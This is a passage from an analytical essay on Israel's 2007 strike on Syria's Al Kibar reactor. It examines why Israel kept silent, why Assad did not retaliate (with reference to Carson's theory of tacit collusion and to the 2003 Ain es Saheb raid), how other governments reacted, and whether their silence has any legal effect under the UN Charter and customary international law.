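Israel at first refused to acknowledge the strike. Its military censor allowed Israeli journalists to repeat only what the Western press had already published, and Weitz found that many observers thought the restrictions were unusually severe. Israeli censors normally protect military secrets, but commentators suspected that this time the government also wanted to reduce the pressure on Assad to retaliate. Others suggested that it wanted to avoid a debate at home about whether the intelligence justified an attack. The government could easily have had both motives, though the planning before the raid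 provides much better evidence for the first.

Within two days of the strike, the Turkish press reported that Israeli fuel tanks had turned up in the provinces of Hatay and Gaziantep, both on the Syrian border, which fits the route Makovsky describes. Turkey's foreign minister protested to the Israeli envoy. Israeli television later reported that Erdogan had pressed Olmert in London to account publicly for the raid, according to Oneindia's *Olmert says apologised to Turkey over Syria strike* (2007). If so, Erdogan, who is said to have carried the offer of quiet, was uncomfortable with it seven weeks after the strike.

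Olmert apologised to Erdogan at that meeting but admitted nothing. JTA's *Israel moved to mollify Turkey over its airstrike* quotes him telling his cabinet on 28 October that "if indeed Israeli planes strayed into Turkish air space", they had not done so deliberately.

Officials in Washington were less careful. CNN reported that the target was a shipment of weapons for Hezbollah and that the bombs had left a big hole in the desert. On 11 September the American government confirmed that an air strike had taken place. Within days the *Washington Post* had linked the target to North Korean nuclear help, and by 16 September the British press had a code name for the raid, Operation Orchard.

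Much of this reporting was confused. One unnamed expert told the *Post* that Syria had been using the site to extract uranium from phosphates. Arms Control Wonk (2007) called this claim "technical nonsense" and suggested that whoever leaked the North Korean connection was trying to influence the nuclear talks with Pyongyang. The suspicion is reasonable, since officials in Washington were fighting over those talks and the leaks named the country that Rice wanted to keep at the table. Several Israeli analysts told foreign reporters that they doubted the target was nuclear, asking why Syria would put such a sensitive plant so near its troubled borders with Iraq and Turkey. These doubts made it easier for Syria to maintain its denials, even after the press had started to print the truth.

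Israeli politicians also struggled to keep quiet. In mid-September the chairman of a parliamentary committee asked Yadlin not to discuss Syria, but Yadlin reportedly told the members that Israel had restored its deterrence since the Lebanon war. On 19 September Benjamin Netanyahu, then leader of the opposition, told Israeli television that he had supported the operation and that Olmert had informed him "from the start". Colleagues rebuked him sharply, and Weitz thinks this may have discouraged others from talking. Netanyahu's adviser Uzi Arad nevertheless told *Newsweek* that he knew what had happened and that it would "stun everyone".

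Israeli voters seem to have understood the hints. In one poll Olmert's approval rating rose from 25 to 35 per cent after the raid, though he had not publicly claimed it. He said only that the security services were showing unusual courage and that the government could not always show the public its cards. On 17 September he offered to make peace with Syria without preconditions, which is at least consistent with the conciliatory message *Der Spiegel* describes.

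On 2 October, the day after Assad's BBC interview, the Israeli army confirmed that it had attacked a military target "deep inside Syria". (Weitz gives the date as 3 October.) The newspaper *Haaretz* had asked the censor to lift the ban. The army gave no details of the target or the force involved, and the censor prohibited their publication. After this, Israel's silence concerned only what it had destroyed and how, which it did not admit until 2018. The army admitted almost exactly as much as Assad had the day before. That may have been a coincidence produced by the *Haaretz* request, but it meant that Israel did not contradict him.

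On 14 October, less than six weeks after the raid, the *New York Times* reported, citing American and Israeli sources, that the target was a partly built reactor of North Korean design. Newspaper readers could now know who had attacked, what they had probably hit and who had helped to build it, so whatever the silence did for Assad after that date, it did not keep these facts from the outside world.

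### How Syria cleared the site

Syria meanwhile removed the evidence. In late October the *New York Times* published satellite photographs showing that almost nothing remained of the building. Syria had done most of the work in about seven weeks, which astonished American intelligence officials, who thought such a job would normally take up to a year. Around the same time Syrian officials took foreign journalists to one of the suspected target sites to show them that nothing was amiss. By January 2008 a new building of similar shape stood where the reactor had been. One outside expert thought it was probably a cover for digging out what was left underneath.

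David Albright, the former weapons inspector, believed that Syria was hiding evidence of wrongdoing. Uzi Even, an Israeli scientist who had helped found Israel's nuclear centre at Dimona, thought the plant was for processing plutonium and assembling a bomb, and that the Syrians had buried it in soil because they feared radiation. His theory does not fit the evidence the IAEA later gathered, which pointed to an unfuelled reactor.

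Syria's silence after the strike removed much of the doubt that the "low confidence" assessment had left in Bush's mind. He wrote in his memoir that if the building had been an innocent laboratory, Assad would have been protesting loudly at the United Nations. The inference is fairly strong, though a state that had lost a secret missile depot might also have kept quiet.

### Bush's proposal to reveal the strike

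Bush recalled suggesting to Olmert by telephone that they keep the operation secret for a while and then reveal it to isolate the Syrian government. Olmert asked for total secrecy because he wanted to avoid anything that might force Assad to retaliate. This account relies on Bush's memory, but it agrees with what Olmert had told Cheney at dinner in June, when the strike was only a possibility.

Bush's advisers were divided. Cheney still wanted to expose North Korea's part in the project, while Rice, with the talks in mind, argued for honouring Israel's request. Makovsky reports that she prevailed.

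Olmert's position softened as the danger of retaliation faded. Members of the congressional intelligence committees were angry that nobody had briefed them, and when Bush asked for permission to brief some of them, Olmert agreed. By then he was privately telling foreign visitors and leaders about the strike himself. The Japanese newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* reported that on 27 February 2008 he told Japan's prime minister, Yasuo Fukuda, that the target was a nuclear-related facility under construction with North Korean help. When the congressmen asked him about the raid in March, he said he had never addressed it in public, and then mentioned the Israeli fuel tanks near the Turkish border. Israeli journalists still had to attribute the story to foreign sources.

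## Why Syria did not retaliate

As Dagan had predicted, Assad did not respond to the unclaimed strike with force. Political scientists have since developed a general theory of how silence limits escalation. The theory supports the Israeli idea on broader grounds than a psychological profile of one man, but it also shows how little one case without retaliation can prove.

### Why enemies sometimes keep each other's secrets

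Austin Carson, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, set out the theory in an article on the Korean War, *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), and in his book *Secret Wars* (2018). From late 1950 to spring 1953, the Soviet Union secretly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 people to serve in air combat and anti-aircraft roles in Korea. Soviet records credit them with shooting down 1,097 enemy aircraft. John Schuessler of Texas A&M University gives these figures in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020). American intelligence soon detected the Soviet pilots, but Washington kept quiet about them.

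The common reasons for military secrecy, such as protecting methods or hiding an unpopular war from voters, don't explain why an enemy would help keep the secret. Carson attributes this to both sides' fear of a much larger war. He calls their behaviour "tacit collusion", which, according to a Lawfare review of his book, mostly means unspoken cooperation between rivals.

Carson argues that publicity can widen a war in two ways. It gives hawks at home a reason to demand retaliation, which even dictators may find hard to resist. It can also lead rivals to misjudge how far the other side means to go. Hiding an intervention reduces the pressure from hawks and shows the enemy, who usually finds out anyway, that the intervener wants to keep the war limited. Carson borrows the idea of a "backstage" from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who studied how people protect their own and each other's dignity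 in everyday life. Backstage, rivals can break the limits of a war without an audience that would push them to escalate.

Dan Reiter of Emory University asks in the roundtable why "the fig leaf of public denial" should matter when everyone knows what has happened. Carson replies that press coverage weakens the effect of secrecy without removing it, because a government that refuses to confirm the obvious still shows that it wants to avoid a wider conflict. This could explain why Israel's silence might have helped even after the *New York Times* identified the target as a reactor in October 2007. Assad could dismiss a newspaper story based on unnamed officials more easily than a speech by Olmert.

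Israel's silence may also have signaled its intentions to Assad. Scholars usually think publicity makes a threat or promise credible, but Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue in *Covert Communication* that an adversary can understand and believe messages sent through covert action. They cite Richard Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia as an attempt to send one. In 2007 Olmert was unpopular and gave up the chance to boast of a military success, which was some evidence that he did not want a war. A private message through Erdogan could also have reassured Assad, and Israel could have sent one even if it had claimed the strike.

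The theory of audience costs deals more directly with the consequences of doing nothing. Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a crisis as a contest in which each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers political damage, which increases as the public confrontation goes on. A leader with a strong domestic audience, such as an elected leader, is therefore less likely to back down.

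People often use "audience cost" more loosely, to mean the political damage a leader suffers for visibly failing to respond to an attack. In Fearon's sense, the cost comes from backing down in a public contest, and Assad had hardly entered one. He had never publicly threatened to defend the reactor, which officially did not exist, so he had little to back down from. Scholars still disagree about whether leaders really incur audience costs and how anyone could measure them, as *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* explains.

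Carson's work may not apply fully to Al Kibar. He studied major powers intervening in wars that had already begun, while the Israeli raid was a single peacetime attack by one regional enemy on another. Even among his 16 cases, his explanation fitted both outcome and process in only 12. Schuessler adds that secrecy probably limits wars only when the stakes are moderate, since a government facing a defeat it cannot accept may prefer escalation. Assad's stakes were arguably moderate once the reactor had been destroyed, because retaliation could not restore it.

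### A simple model of Assad's choice

Let C be the political cost to Assad of doing nothing, and W the cost he expects from retaliating, which is mostly the risk of war with Israel. He retaliates if C is greater than W. A public Israeli claim would probably raise C, because more people would know about the attack and expect him to answer it. Silence therefore changes the outcome only if

C under silence < W < C under a public claim

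The table shows three cases in which W is 10. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters.

| Effect of silence | C under silence | C under a public claim | If Israel stays silent | If Israel claims the strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive | 4 | 14 | Assad does nothing | Assad retaliates |
| Unnecessary | 4 | 7 | Assad does nothing | Assad does nothing |
| Insufficient | 12 | 14 | Assad retaliates | Assad retaliates |

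Syria's failure to retaliate is consistent with two explanations. Israel's silence may have kept Assad from retaliating, or he may not have retaliated even if Israel had claimed the strike. The outcome rules out only a third possibility, that he would retaliate despite the silence. Suppose an observer in August 2007 had given the first two explanations a 40 per cent chance each and the third 20 per cent. After Syria did not respond to the raid, the observer should raise the first two to 50 per cent each, but would have no new reason to favour one over the other.

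To decide between them, we would need to know what Assad would have done if Olmert had announced the strike the next morning. He did not, so the best available evidence is about the likely size of C and W, and how Assad behaved on other occasions.

### How much doing nothing cost Assad

Syria's own secrecy limited domestic pressure to retaliate. Suleiman had hidden the reactor even from the army's chief of staff, so few people in the government knew what Syria had lost, and ordinary Syrians knew even less. Andrew Tabler, an American Syria expert who was in Damascus at the time, told Makovsky that nobody there believed Assad had secretly built a reactor or that Israel had destroyed one, and that "people believed the regime."

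This supports the idea that C was low under silence, but it also suggests that a public claim might not have raised C much. People who believed their government over the foreign press might have believed it over Olmert too. One foreigner's impression of opinion in a police state is also weak evidence. In the roundtable, Jessica Weeks of the University of Wisconsin–Madison argues that an autocrat depends less than an elected leader on public support, and that the elites who matter to him know what is happening even when the public does not. Assad's main audience may therefore have been a small group of officers and relatives, who could see for themselves that he had not responded.

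If Makovsky's Israeli sources are right, Olmert also tried to limit Assad's embarrassment among other Arab states. Israel briefed Egypt and Jordan on the raid and urged their leaders not to comment. Condemnation from Cairo or Amman might have made Assad's inaction look worse.

Hayden's analysts evidently thought that C would be high, since they expected war. But Hayden told Ynet that Dagan had been trying to get him to persuade Bush to send B-2 stealth bombers, and that he was sure this American attack would lead to all-out war. Assad would have found an American raid much harder to play down than an unclaimed Israeli one. Since the American raid never happened, the quiet after September 2007 did not test Hayden's forecast.

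Olmert claimed that Syria had put its mobile missiles on full alert. If Assad seriously considered firing them, C was probably close to W, and he could have retaliated if Israel had publicly claimed the strike. But he could also have ordered the alert as a precaution against more Israeli attacks.

### Other reasons for restraint

The most obvious rival explanation is that Israel was much stronger. Syria could have hit Israeli cities with missiles, but it would probably have lost the war that followed. Makovsky notes that the International Institute for Strategic Studies credited Israel with as many as 200 nuclear warheads, though Israel has never confirmed having any. Assad had stayed out of the 2006 war, and The Daily Beast's *The One Where Israel Bombed Syria* says he had kept the border with Israel quiet, as his father had after the 1973 war. If W was 20 rather than 10, a public claim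 that raised C to 14 would still not have led Assad to attack.

Assad's later behaviour partly supports this explanation. The Washington Institute's *Military Strikes on Syria* (2017), by the military analyst Michael Eisenstadt, finds that Assad often backed down when he faced a determined opponent. Syria began firing missiles at Israeli aircraft only after its victory in Aleppo in December 2016, a change Eisenstadt attributes to Assad's new confidence. Firing at attacking aircraft is a much smaller step than bombarding Israel, but the change suggests that Assad's view of his own strength affected how he responded.

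Israel's superiority was well known in 2007, however. Hayden's analysts knew this and still expected war, and Barak wanted more time to prepare for one. Israel's strength made Syrian restraint likely, but people who had studied the balance of power did not feel they could count on it.

Syria was also isolated. It had lost its position in Lebanon, the United States was hostile, and no ally had publicly committed to defending the reactor, because hardly any ally knew about it. According to Makovsky, Olmert flew to Moscow to brief the Russians, who had close ties with Assad. A war would have left Syria dependent on Iran and Hezbollah. But Hayden had expected war for much the same reason, that Assad was weak. Since Syria's weak position could have explained either war or restraint, it does little to explain why Syria did not retaliate.

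A third explanation is that Assad wanted to hide his violation of the safeguards agreement. Retaliation would have led other governments to ask what Israel had bombed, and Syria would have had to show them a demolished reactor or invent a target important enough to fight over. Syria's behaviour fits this explanation well. It cleared the site within weeks, gave several different accounts and did not ask for a Security Council meeting.

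Syria's wish to hide the reactor is only partly a rival explanation to the theory of silence, because Syria could keep quiet more easily if Israel did too. If Israel had published the photographs on 7 September, Syria would have had less to hide, although it might still have denied everything, as it did when Washington published its evidence the following year. The wish for concealment is probably a better explanation of why Syria did not complain more loudly than of why it did not attack.

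Finally, Assad was interested in talks with Israel, as he had told Erdogan five months before the raid. In London in October, Olmert asked Erdogan to find out whether Assad was still interested, and indirect talks followed in 2008. Assad would have lost this opening by going to war. His interest predated the raid, so Israel's silence cannot have created it.

But Syria withdrew from the talks that December in protest at Israel's war in Gaza. Assad was therefore willing to give them up, less than a year after they started, over a war in which Israel had not attacked Syria. One possible reason is that the Gaza war was public and Arabs expected a response, whereas few of them knew much about the reactor. Leaving negotiations is also far less dangerous than starting a war, so the comparison shows only that Assad did not value the talks above everything else.

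None of these explanations includes the size of the attack, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the silence. Israel deliberately chose the smaller air option, "Skinny Shkedi", against a remote building, and then said nothing. Weeks raises a similar problem with Carson's cases, because leaders who choose secrecy also choose how risky their operations are. Syria might have reacted in much the same way if Israel had claimed the strike, and the larger "Fat Shkedi" might have started a war even if Israel had stayed silent.

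### Ain es Saheb, the strike that Israel claimed

Israel had openly bombed Syria once before while Assad was president. On 5 October 2003, about twelve hours after a Palestinian Islamic Jihad suicide bombing in Haifa, Israeli aircraft attacked an alleged militant training camp at Ain es Saheb, north-west of Damascus. Dawn's *Israeli planes attack Syria* called it Israel's deepest strike in Syria since the 1973 war. The raid injured at least one guard, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies (2003).

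Israel acknowledged the attack at once. Its ambassador to the United Nations, Dan Gillerman, defended it as a "measured defensive response", DefenceTalk reported. Syria still did not retaliate, which suggests that a public claim alone was not enough to force Assad to fight.

Syria did not use force after an Israeli air strike on its territory in 2003. It denounced the raid as a "grave escalation" but said its response would be diplomatic. The same day, Foreign Minister Farouk al-Sharaa described a missile attack on a civilian site in a letter to the United Nations, which Syria's ambassador forwarded (Mekdad, 2003). He said Syria was able to deter Israel but would exercise restraint, and he asked for an immediate meeting of the Security Council. The Council met in emergency session, and Syria asked it to adopt a resolution condemning the raid (United Nations, 2003).

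In 2003, Israel openly struck near Damascus, and Assad avoided fighting without pretending that nothing had happened. He could complain to the Security Council and present his restraint as responsible. In the model's terms, C under a public claim was below W, so silence would have been unnecessary. The 2003 case is the best evidence against the view that silence prevented a war in 2007.

However, Assad's restraint after Ain es Saheb does not show that he would have held back after a claimed strike on the reactor. The training camp at Ain es Saheb, which a Palestinian group said was no longer in use, mattered far less to him than a secret reactor that Syria had been building for about six years. Nobody is reported to have died at the camp, while Makovsky puts the dead at Al Kibar at ten or more. A public Israeli claim in 2007 would therefore probably have done Assad more harm than the one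 in 2003 did. Retaliation was probably also more dangerous in 2003, because American troops had occupied neighbouring Iraq that spring. By 2007 they were tied down there, and Israel had fought poorly in Lebanon.

Syria wanted the Security Council to discuss the 2003 attack but not the 2007 one. It had nothing at the camp comparable to the reactor to hide. This supports the view that Syria was trying to hide its treaty violation in 2007, at least as an explanation of its diplomatic behaviour.

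### What happened after the secret came out

The American government published its evidence about the reactor in April 2008, and Israel officially admitted the strike in March 2018. Syria did not strike back after either disclosure, and in 2018 it hardly reacted. The Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *Bashar Assad’s Deafening Silence* describes the Syrian government as confused by Israel's announcement and notes that Assad had never admitted trying to build a reactor.

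Each of these disclosures made the strike more public and neither led to retaliation, but they do not show how Syria would have reacted to a public claim just after the attack. A claim is most dangerous then, because people expect a response and nobody yet knows whether there will be more bombs. By April 2008 Assad had already gone more than seven months without responding, and he was in indirect talks with Israel. The claim that month also came from Washington rather than from Israel, which still did not admit what it had destroyed, so Israel and Syria were not yet contradicting each other in public.

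The 2018 admission is even weaker evidence. By then Syria had been through seven years of civil war, and Assad depended on Russia, Iran and Hezbollah to stay in power. Retaliating over a building he had lost eleven years earlier, and still denied was a reactor, would have made little sense. The disclosures show that publicity could not restart the crisis once it had passed, but not what publicity would have done in the first days.

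Syria also did not retaliate for a later attack on the programme. On 1 August 2008 snipers killed Suleiman, a friend and senior aide of Assad, while he was giving a dinner at his weekend house in the port of Tartus. Makovsky writes that the Mossad and Israeli naval commandos are believed to have carried out the killing together, and that Israel has never acknowledged it. Syria's inaction after both attacks fits the theory that silence helps, but it also fits the view that Assad would have avoided a war with Israel in any case.

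### What the case can prove

The raid shows that a state can destroy an important secret facility, say nothing officially, and avoid a war even though it is soon obvious who attacked. Press leaks therefore need not undo any effect that official silence has. The raid cannot show that silence was necessary, because nobody knows how Assad would have responded if Israel had claimed the strike, and several other things also pushed him towards restraint.

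We know much more about why Israel kept quiet than about why Assad did. The Forward's *Israeli Silence on Syria Is Strategic* reports that a former Olmert aide confirmed Bush's account of Olmert's motive. It also lists other advantages Israelis see in silence, such as protecting spies and making it easier for Muslim neighbours to cooperate discreetly. But almost everything said about Assad's reasoning comes from Israelis and Americans. A record of what he told his generals in September 2007 would be better evidence than any of their interpretations.

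Adding more cases would help only if they included the failures. Reiter points out that governments often conceal or destroy the records of secret operations, so the known cases are unlikely to be a fair sample. Historians could easily find an attack that started a war, but may never hear of one that worked perfectly and stayed hidden.

Silence probably made restraint easier for Assad, who already had good reasons for it. His general caution and his restraint after the strike on the Ain es Saheb camp suggest that he might well have held back anyway, but the reactor was a much greater loss than the camp, and the reported missile alert suggests that war was possible.

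Olmert could choose silence without knowing whether it would prevent a war. Suppose that a public claim would have raised the chance of war by ten percentage points, and that Israel's leaders would have counted a war as a loss of 100 units. Silence would then have been worth up to 10 units to them. These numbers are again only illustrative, but the benefit could be large even if silence was probably unnecessary. Israel gave up public credit for the raid and the open warning to Iran and North Korea that Cheney had wanted. Both losses were small, since Israeli voters and the foreign press soon worked out what had happened.

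## Why other governments said so little, and what their silence means in law

Assad could play down the raid more easily because almost no other government talked about it. After the bombing of Osirak in 1981, governments around the world condemned Israel within days. In 2007 only North Korea did so. Lawyers disagree about how to interpret the difference, because the rules on the use of force depend partly on how states react when one of them uses force.

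### What governments said, September 2007 to April 2008

Syria complained to the UN about the violation of its airspace and accused other countries of ignoring Israel's actions, but it did not ask for a Security Council meeting. France, which held the Council's presidency, said it had received no letter. Russia may have encouraged this restraint. Weitz cites a report that Alexander Sultanov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, urged Syria to go no further than a letter of protest. Other governments could have asked for a meeting, but the Council did not debate the raid.

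No Arab government apart from Syria's commented formally. The Egyptian paper *Al-Ahram Weekly* called this the "synchronized silence of the Arab world". When Syria's vice-president said that Israel had hit an Arab League research centre, the centre denied it but blamed the "Zionist media" rather than him. Iran, Syria's closest ally, made no formal statement either. The speaker of its parliament told reporters in Geneva that the flight over Syria was not meant as a signal to Iran, and President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad reportedly sent his nephew to inspect the damage.

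North Korea's foreign ministry called the raid "a very dangerous provocation" and promised Syria its full support. The reaction was odd because the two countries are far apart and the public knew almost nothing about the target. Some Western commentators concluded that North Koreans had worked or died there. Weitz was more cautious because North Korean state media had also condemned earlier Israeli flights over Syria that killed nobody. The commentators were right about the North Korean link, but the statement alone was weak evidence for it.

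Several other governments wanted to protect the talks on closing North Korea's own nuclear complex at Yongbyon. China reportedly postponed a session because it feared the Americans would bring up Syria. South Korea's chief negotiator, Chun Yung-woo, pointed out that North Korea had just promised not to transfer nuclear technology and asked, "what more is there to discuss?"

American officials said almost nothing in public after confirming the strike. At a press conference on 17 October, Bush refused to confirm any North Korean role. Gates would not confirm the strike, and said only that a Syrian effort to obtain weapons of mass destruction would be a concern. A House resolution supporting Israel's right to defend itself against "an imminent nuclear or military threat from Syria" attracted 15 co-sponsors but never came to a vote.

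Turkey's protest about the fuel tanks, and Olmert's apology, concerned Turkish airspace and not the bombing.

The main critic outside North Korea was Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general. On 15 September the agency said it had no information about an undeclared nuclear facility in Syria and expected any country with such information to share it. In October ElBaradei said that "to bomb first and then ask questions later" undermined the system and did not resolve suspicions. He repeated the complaint in April 2008, when the United States published its evidence, and added that the IAEA should have received it sooner. He was defending the inspection system and did not say that Israel had broken the UN Charter.

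### Why so few governments objected

In mid-2008, Leonard Spector, an American specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, and Avner Cohen, a historian of Israel's nuclear programme, examined other governments' reactions to the strike in *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor*. The simplest explanation they considered for the silence was that governments lacked information. That June, Nabil Fahmy, an Egyptian ambassador, told a Washington forum that governments in the region had too little authoritative information to comment and would be more likely to speak once the IAEA had completed its first inquiry.

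This explains the silence of the first few weeks well, when Syria was saying that Israel had bombed empty land. It explains less after the *New York Times* reported in October that the target was a reactor, and much less after 24 April 2008, when the CIA published a video and an extensive briefing. The Security Council met the next day to discuss how to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and according to the official summary, nobody mentioned the reactor or the raid. Diplomats then spent almost two weeks in Geneva preparing for a review of the NPT, and again nobody criticised Israel. At those talks, the United States and Canada accused Syria and North Korea of misconduct but did not mention that Israel had bombed the site.

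Some governments probably knew more than they admitted. Spector and Cohen cite an Israeli newspaper report that Israel had shared crucial evidence with the United States and several other important states. If so, those governments chose not to comment on evidence they had received.

Syria had also alienated other Arab governments through its alliance with Iran and its interference in Lebanon, and some of them may have been glad to see it lose a secret reactor. That could explain why Egypt or Saudi Arabia said little, but it hardly explains the silence of governments in Latin America and most of Africa, which had little at stake in Arab rivalries. In November 1981, 109 states voted for the General Assembly resolution condemning the Osirak raid, 34 abstained, and only Israel and the United States voted against it.

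Another difference is that Osirak, unlike Al Kibar, was under IAEA safeguards, so governments that condemned Israel in 1981 were defending a country in good standing under the NPT. Anyone who defended Syria risked appearing to defend a treaty violation. This difference best explains the silence from April 2008 on, when a lack of information explains it least. The two explanations together cover most of the period.

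Spector and Cohen's most controversial suggestion was that governments had lost confidence in the alternatives to force. By September 2007 the Security Council had passed two sanctions resolutions against Iran, and Iran was still enriching uranium. Israel could reasonably expect Syria to stall inspectors in the same way. Spector and Cohen thought the persistence of the silence suggested that states were becoming "cautiously more tolerant" of preventive attacks. They thought calling it an endorsement would probably be an overstatement, because silence is a convenient way to avoid taking sides.

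Other governments may have tolerated the strike, but none said so in public. No one proposed a resolution, so there is no vote to compare with the Security Council's 1981 vote on Israel's strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor. The governments' silence is consistent with tolerance, but also with indifference or a wish not to annoy Washington.

Syria's own behaviour probably mattered at least as much. It had taken the Ain es Saheb raid to the Security Council but did not do the same in 2007, and governments rarely campaign for a victim that is trying to avoid discussion of the attack.

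Israel's silence had a similar effect. After Osirak, a government that said nothing might have seemed to accept the Begin Doctrine, but in 2007 Olmert did not ask other governments to accept anything. Israel's open military action in Syria after Assad fell is a rough comparison. Turkey, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and a few other states condemned it, according to the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Actions in Syria and the Outer Limits of Self-Defence*. But that operation was also much larger and was against a new government with far fewer enemies, so openness is only one possible reason for the condemnation.

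### What the UN Charter required

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state". The Security Council can authorise exceptions, but it had not authorised force against Syria. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, notes in an article on Israeli strikes in Syria that the ban must be read with Article 51, which preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state that uses this right must immediately report its actions to the Security Council.

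Syria had not attacked Israel in 2007, so Israel could only have claimed a right to act before an attack. The traditional test, from an 1837 Anglo-American dispute over a ship, the *Caroline*, allows a state to strike first if an attack is imminent and only force can stop it. In a comment on a 2012 blog post about Al Kibar, the legal scholar Craig Martin instead classed the raid as preventive self-defence, which is force against a danger that may develop later. The reactor had not started operating, so any Syrian bomb was still a long way off.

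The Bush administration had claimed a broader right of self-defense in its 2002 National Security Strategy, which allowed action "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". Most other governments rejected that claim. Rice, then national security adviser, had also said that a state should first exhaust other means, including diplomacy. Israel never took the matter to the IAEA or the Security Council, so the raid did not fully meet even the American standard.

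Israel's best argument would have been that, even if no attack was near, it had to bomb the reactor before it started running because bombing it later would be unsafe. Israel had used this argument for Osirak. In its 1981 letter to the Council, it described that reactor as a mortal danger, warned that it would soon be "hot", and explained that it had attacked on a Sunday to spare foreign experts, though a French engineer died. Israel's representative then invoked Article 51, but the Council still condemned the raid.

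Chachko (2018), in *The Al-Kibar Strike*, points out that the same argument would have been more plausible in 2007 than in 1981, because Al Kibar was clandestine and close to Israel, and Syria was a hostile neighbour. Yet Israel sent no report and claimed no right. Even in the interviews that Israeli leaders gave in 2018, Chachko found only one reference to lawyers vetting the operation, which was that the attorney general, Meni Mazuz, had helped to draft the cabinet decision.

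Lawyers have drawn different conclusions from this. *An unusual silence* (Green, 2007), written seven weeks after the raid, argued that Israel was trying to avoid being judged under international law rather than ignoring it. States that use force usually offer some legal excuse, however thin, but Israel had learned from Osirak that a weak one invites condemnation. Christine Gray, a leading scholar of the law on force, also thought the silence might show that Israel did not consider pre-emption a plausible defence. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, gave some support to this reasoning in its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, when it said that failure to report to the Security Council could be one sign that a state did not believe it was acting in self-defence.

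Chachko disagrees, because the 2018 interviews show that Israel kept quiet mainly to avoid a war. Olmert's request for American silence before the raid supports her view. But fear of war cannot explain why Israel still offered no legal justification in 2018, when retaliation was no longer a serious risk. Israel may have doubted its case or seen no advantage in reopening the argument.

### Whether silence can change the law

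The question matters beyond Al Kibar because much of international law is custom. A customary rule needs a general practice among states and a belief that the practice is lawful (*opinio juris*). If states attacked secret reactors and others accepted the attacks as lawful, a right to carry them out could gradually develop.

Silence can count as acceptance under conditions set by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. States must have failed to react over time, they must have been "in a position to react", and the circumstances must have "called for some reaction". Most of the dispute over Al Kibar is about the last condition.

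In *Question on 2007 Strike Against Syria and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2012), Marty Lederman, a Georgetown law professor and former Justice Department official, asked whether the international community's "virtual silence" about the raid had any effect on the law of self-defence. He cited two articles as stressing that silence, one by Andrew Garwood-Gowers, an Australian law professor, in the *Journal of Conflict and Security Law* in 2011, and one by Leah Schloss, then a student at Georgetown.

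Arms Control Law's *Syria Update, and the Evolution of a Right of Counterproliferation-Oriented Preemptive Self-Defense* (2013) contrasts the condemnation of Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor with the reaction in 2007, when it concludes the facts "probably support general acquiescence". It predicted much the same response to the Israeli strikes in Syria in spring 2013. Chachko, however, thinks it would be unwise to assume that quiet governments agreed with Israel, though she thinks the change since 1981 will influence later arguments about what states accept.

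Her strongest evidence is from 2018. By then Israel had admitted the raid and the IAEA had judged that the building was very likely a reactor, so governments could no longer plead ignorance. They still said little, but they also had new reasons not to complain. Assad had spent years killing his own people, and the Islamic State had for a time controlled the area around the site. Few governments would have wanted to argue publicly that the reactor should still be standing.

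Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, denies that the silence of 2007 or 2018 has legal significance. In *Why Al-Kibar Does Not Contribute to Pre-Emptive Self-Defence* (Opinio Juris, 2018), he relies on the Nicaragua judgment, in which the ICJ refused "to ascribe to States legal views which they do not themselves advance". American officials had given political reasons for intervening in other countries but had not claimed a new legal right to do so, so the court found no change in the law. Israel had not claimed a legal right either, and Heller concludes that other states had no legal position to accept or reject, so the circumstances did not call for a reaction.

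Chachko replied that the Commission's own commentary is broader, covering practices that affect the interests of the silent state whether or not anyone has stated a legal position. On her reading, the bombing itself, or Israel's admission in 2018, might have called for a response. She has a point about the text, but the raid affected Syria's interests far more than anyone else's, and Syria did protest to the UN, though only about its airspace. The raid affected most other countries very little, so their silence carries less weight on her reading.

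Heller also raised the possibility that Israel knew the raid was unlawful and went ahead anyway. A state that breaks a rule without disputing it does nothing to change it. Martin argued more generally that governments often hide operations they believe to be illegal. That argument is less persuasive for Al Kibar, where Israel had a strong military reason to keep quiet.

Lederman had also asked what happens if everybody learns of an operation through leaks. Marko Milanovic, another international lawyer, answered that it makes no difference, because states have to make and contest legal claims in public for customary law to develop. He thought the raid had no legal effect "for the time being", but that later events could lead people to reinterpret it. Heller quotes a similar conclusion from a book by the scholar Tom Ruys, who cites the uncertain facts, Israel's lack of a legal justification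 and the lack of reactions from other states.

Supporters of the acceptance view could point out that the Begin Doctrine was public and that observers in 2007 could easily guess Olmert was following it. But the Security Council had already rejected Begin's legal claim, and governments had no obvious duty to reject it again when Israel had not repeated it.

*Quantum of Silence* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2019), a Harvard study, examines the legal effect of silence across the whole law on the use of force. It concludes that "there is no quantum of silence that has clear doctrinal force". The summary of the study, *Silence and the Use of Force in International Law* (2019), argues that only certain forms of "qualified silence" may have legal effects, and that lawyers should not lightly presume them. States cannot comment on everything other states do, so silence is normal.

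Lewis and colleagues catalogued more than 400 reports of self-defence that states sent to the Security Council between 1945 and 2018, and found that the UN does not routinely tell other member states about them. Some governments may therefore have said nothing because they did not know a claim had been made. Even so, scholars who treat silence as legally significant do so more often than not to support broader rights to use force.

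Governments could read about the bombing of Al Kibar in the newspapers, but Israel had sent no report for them to answer. The Harvard study defines silence as the lack of a public response to a stated legal position, or to conduct that reflects one. By that definition, other governments' lack of response to the raid counts as silence only if Israel's conduct in 2007 reflected a legal position, which is disputed.

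The case against reading the silence as acceptance is therefore stronger. The Lieber Institute's more recent *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* also finds no appreciable support in either the 1981 or the 2007 attack for a new right to use force to stop a hostile state from obtaining weapons of mass destruction. It attributes the lack of outcry in 2007 to Israeli and Syrian secrecy. Israel escaped the condemnation it had received in 1981 but gained no precedent that it could easily cite later.

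### The Non-Aligned Movement's condemnation in 2012

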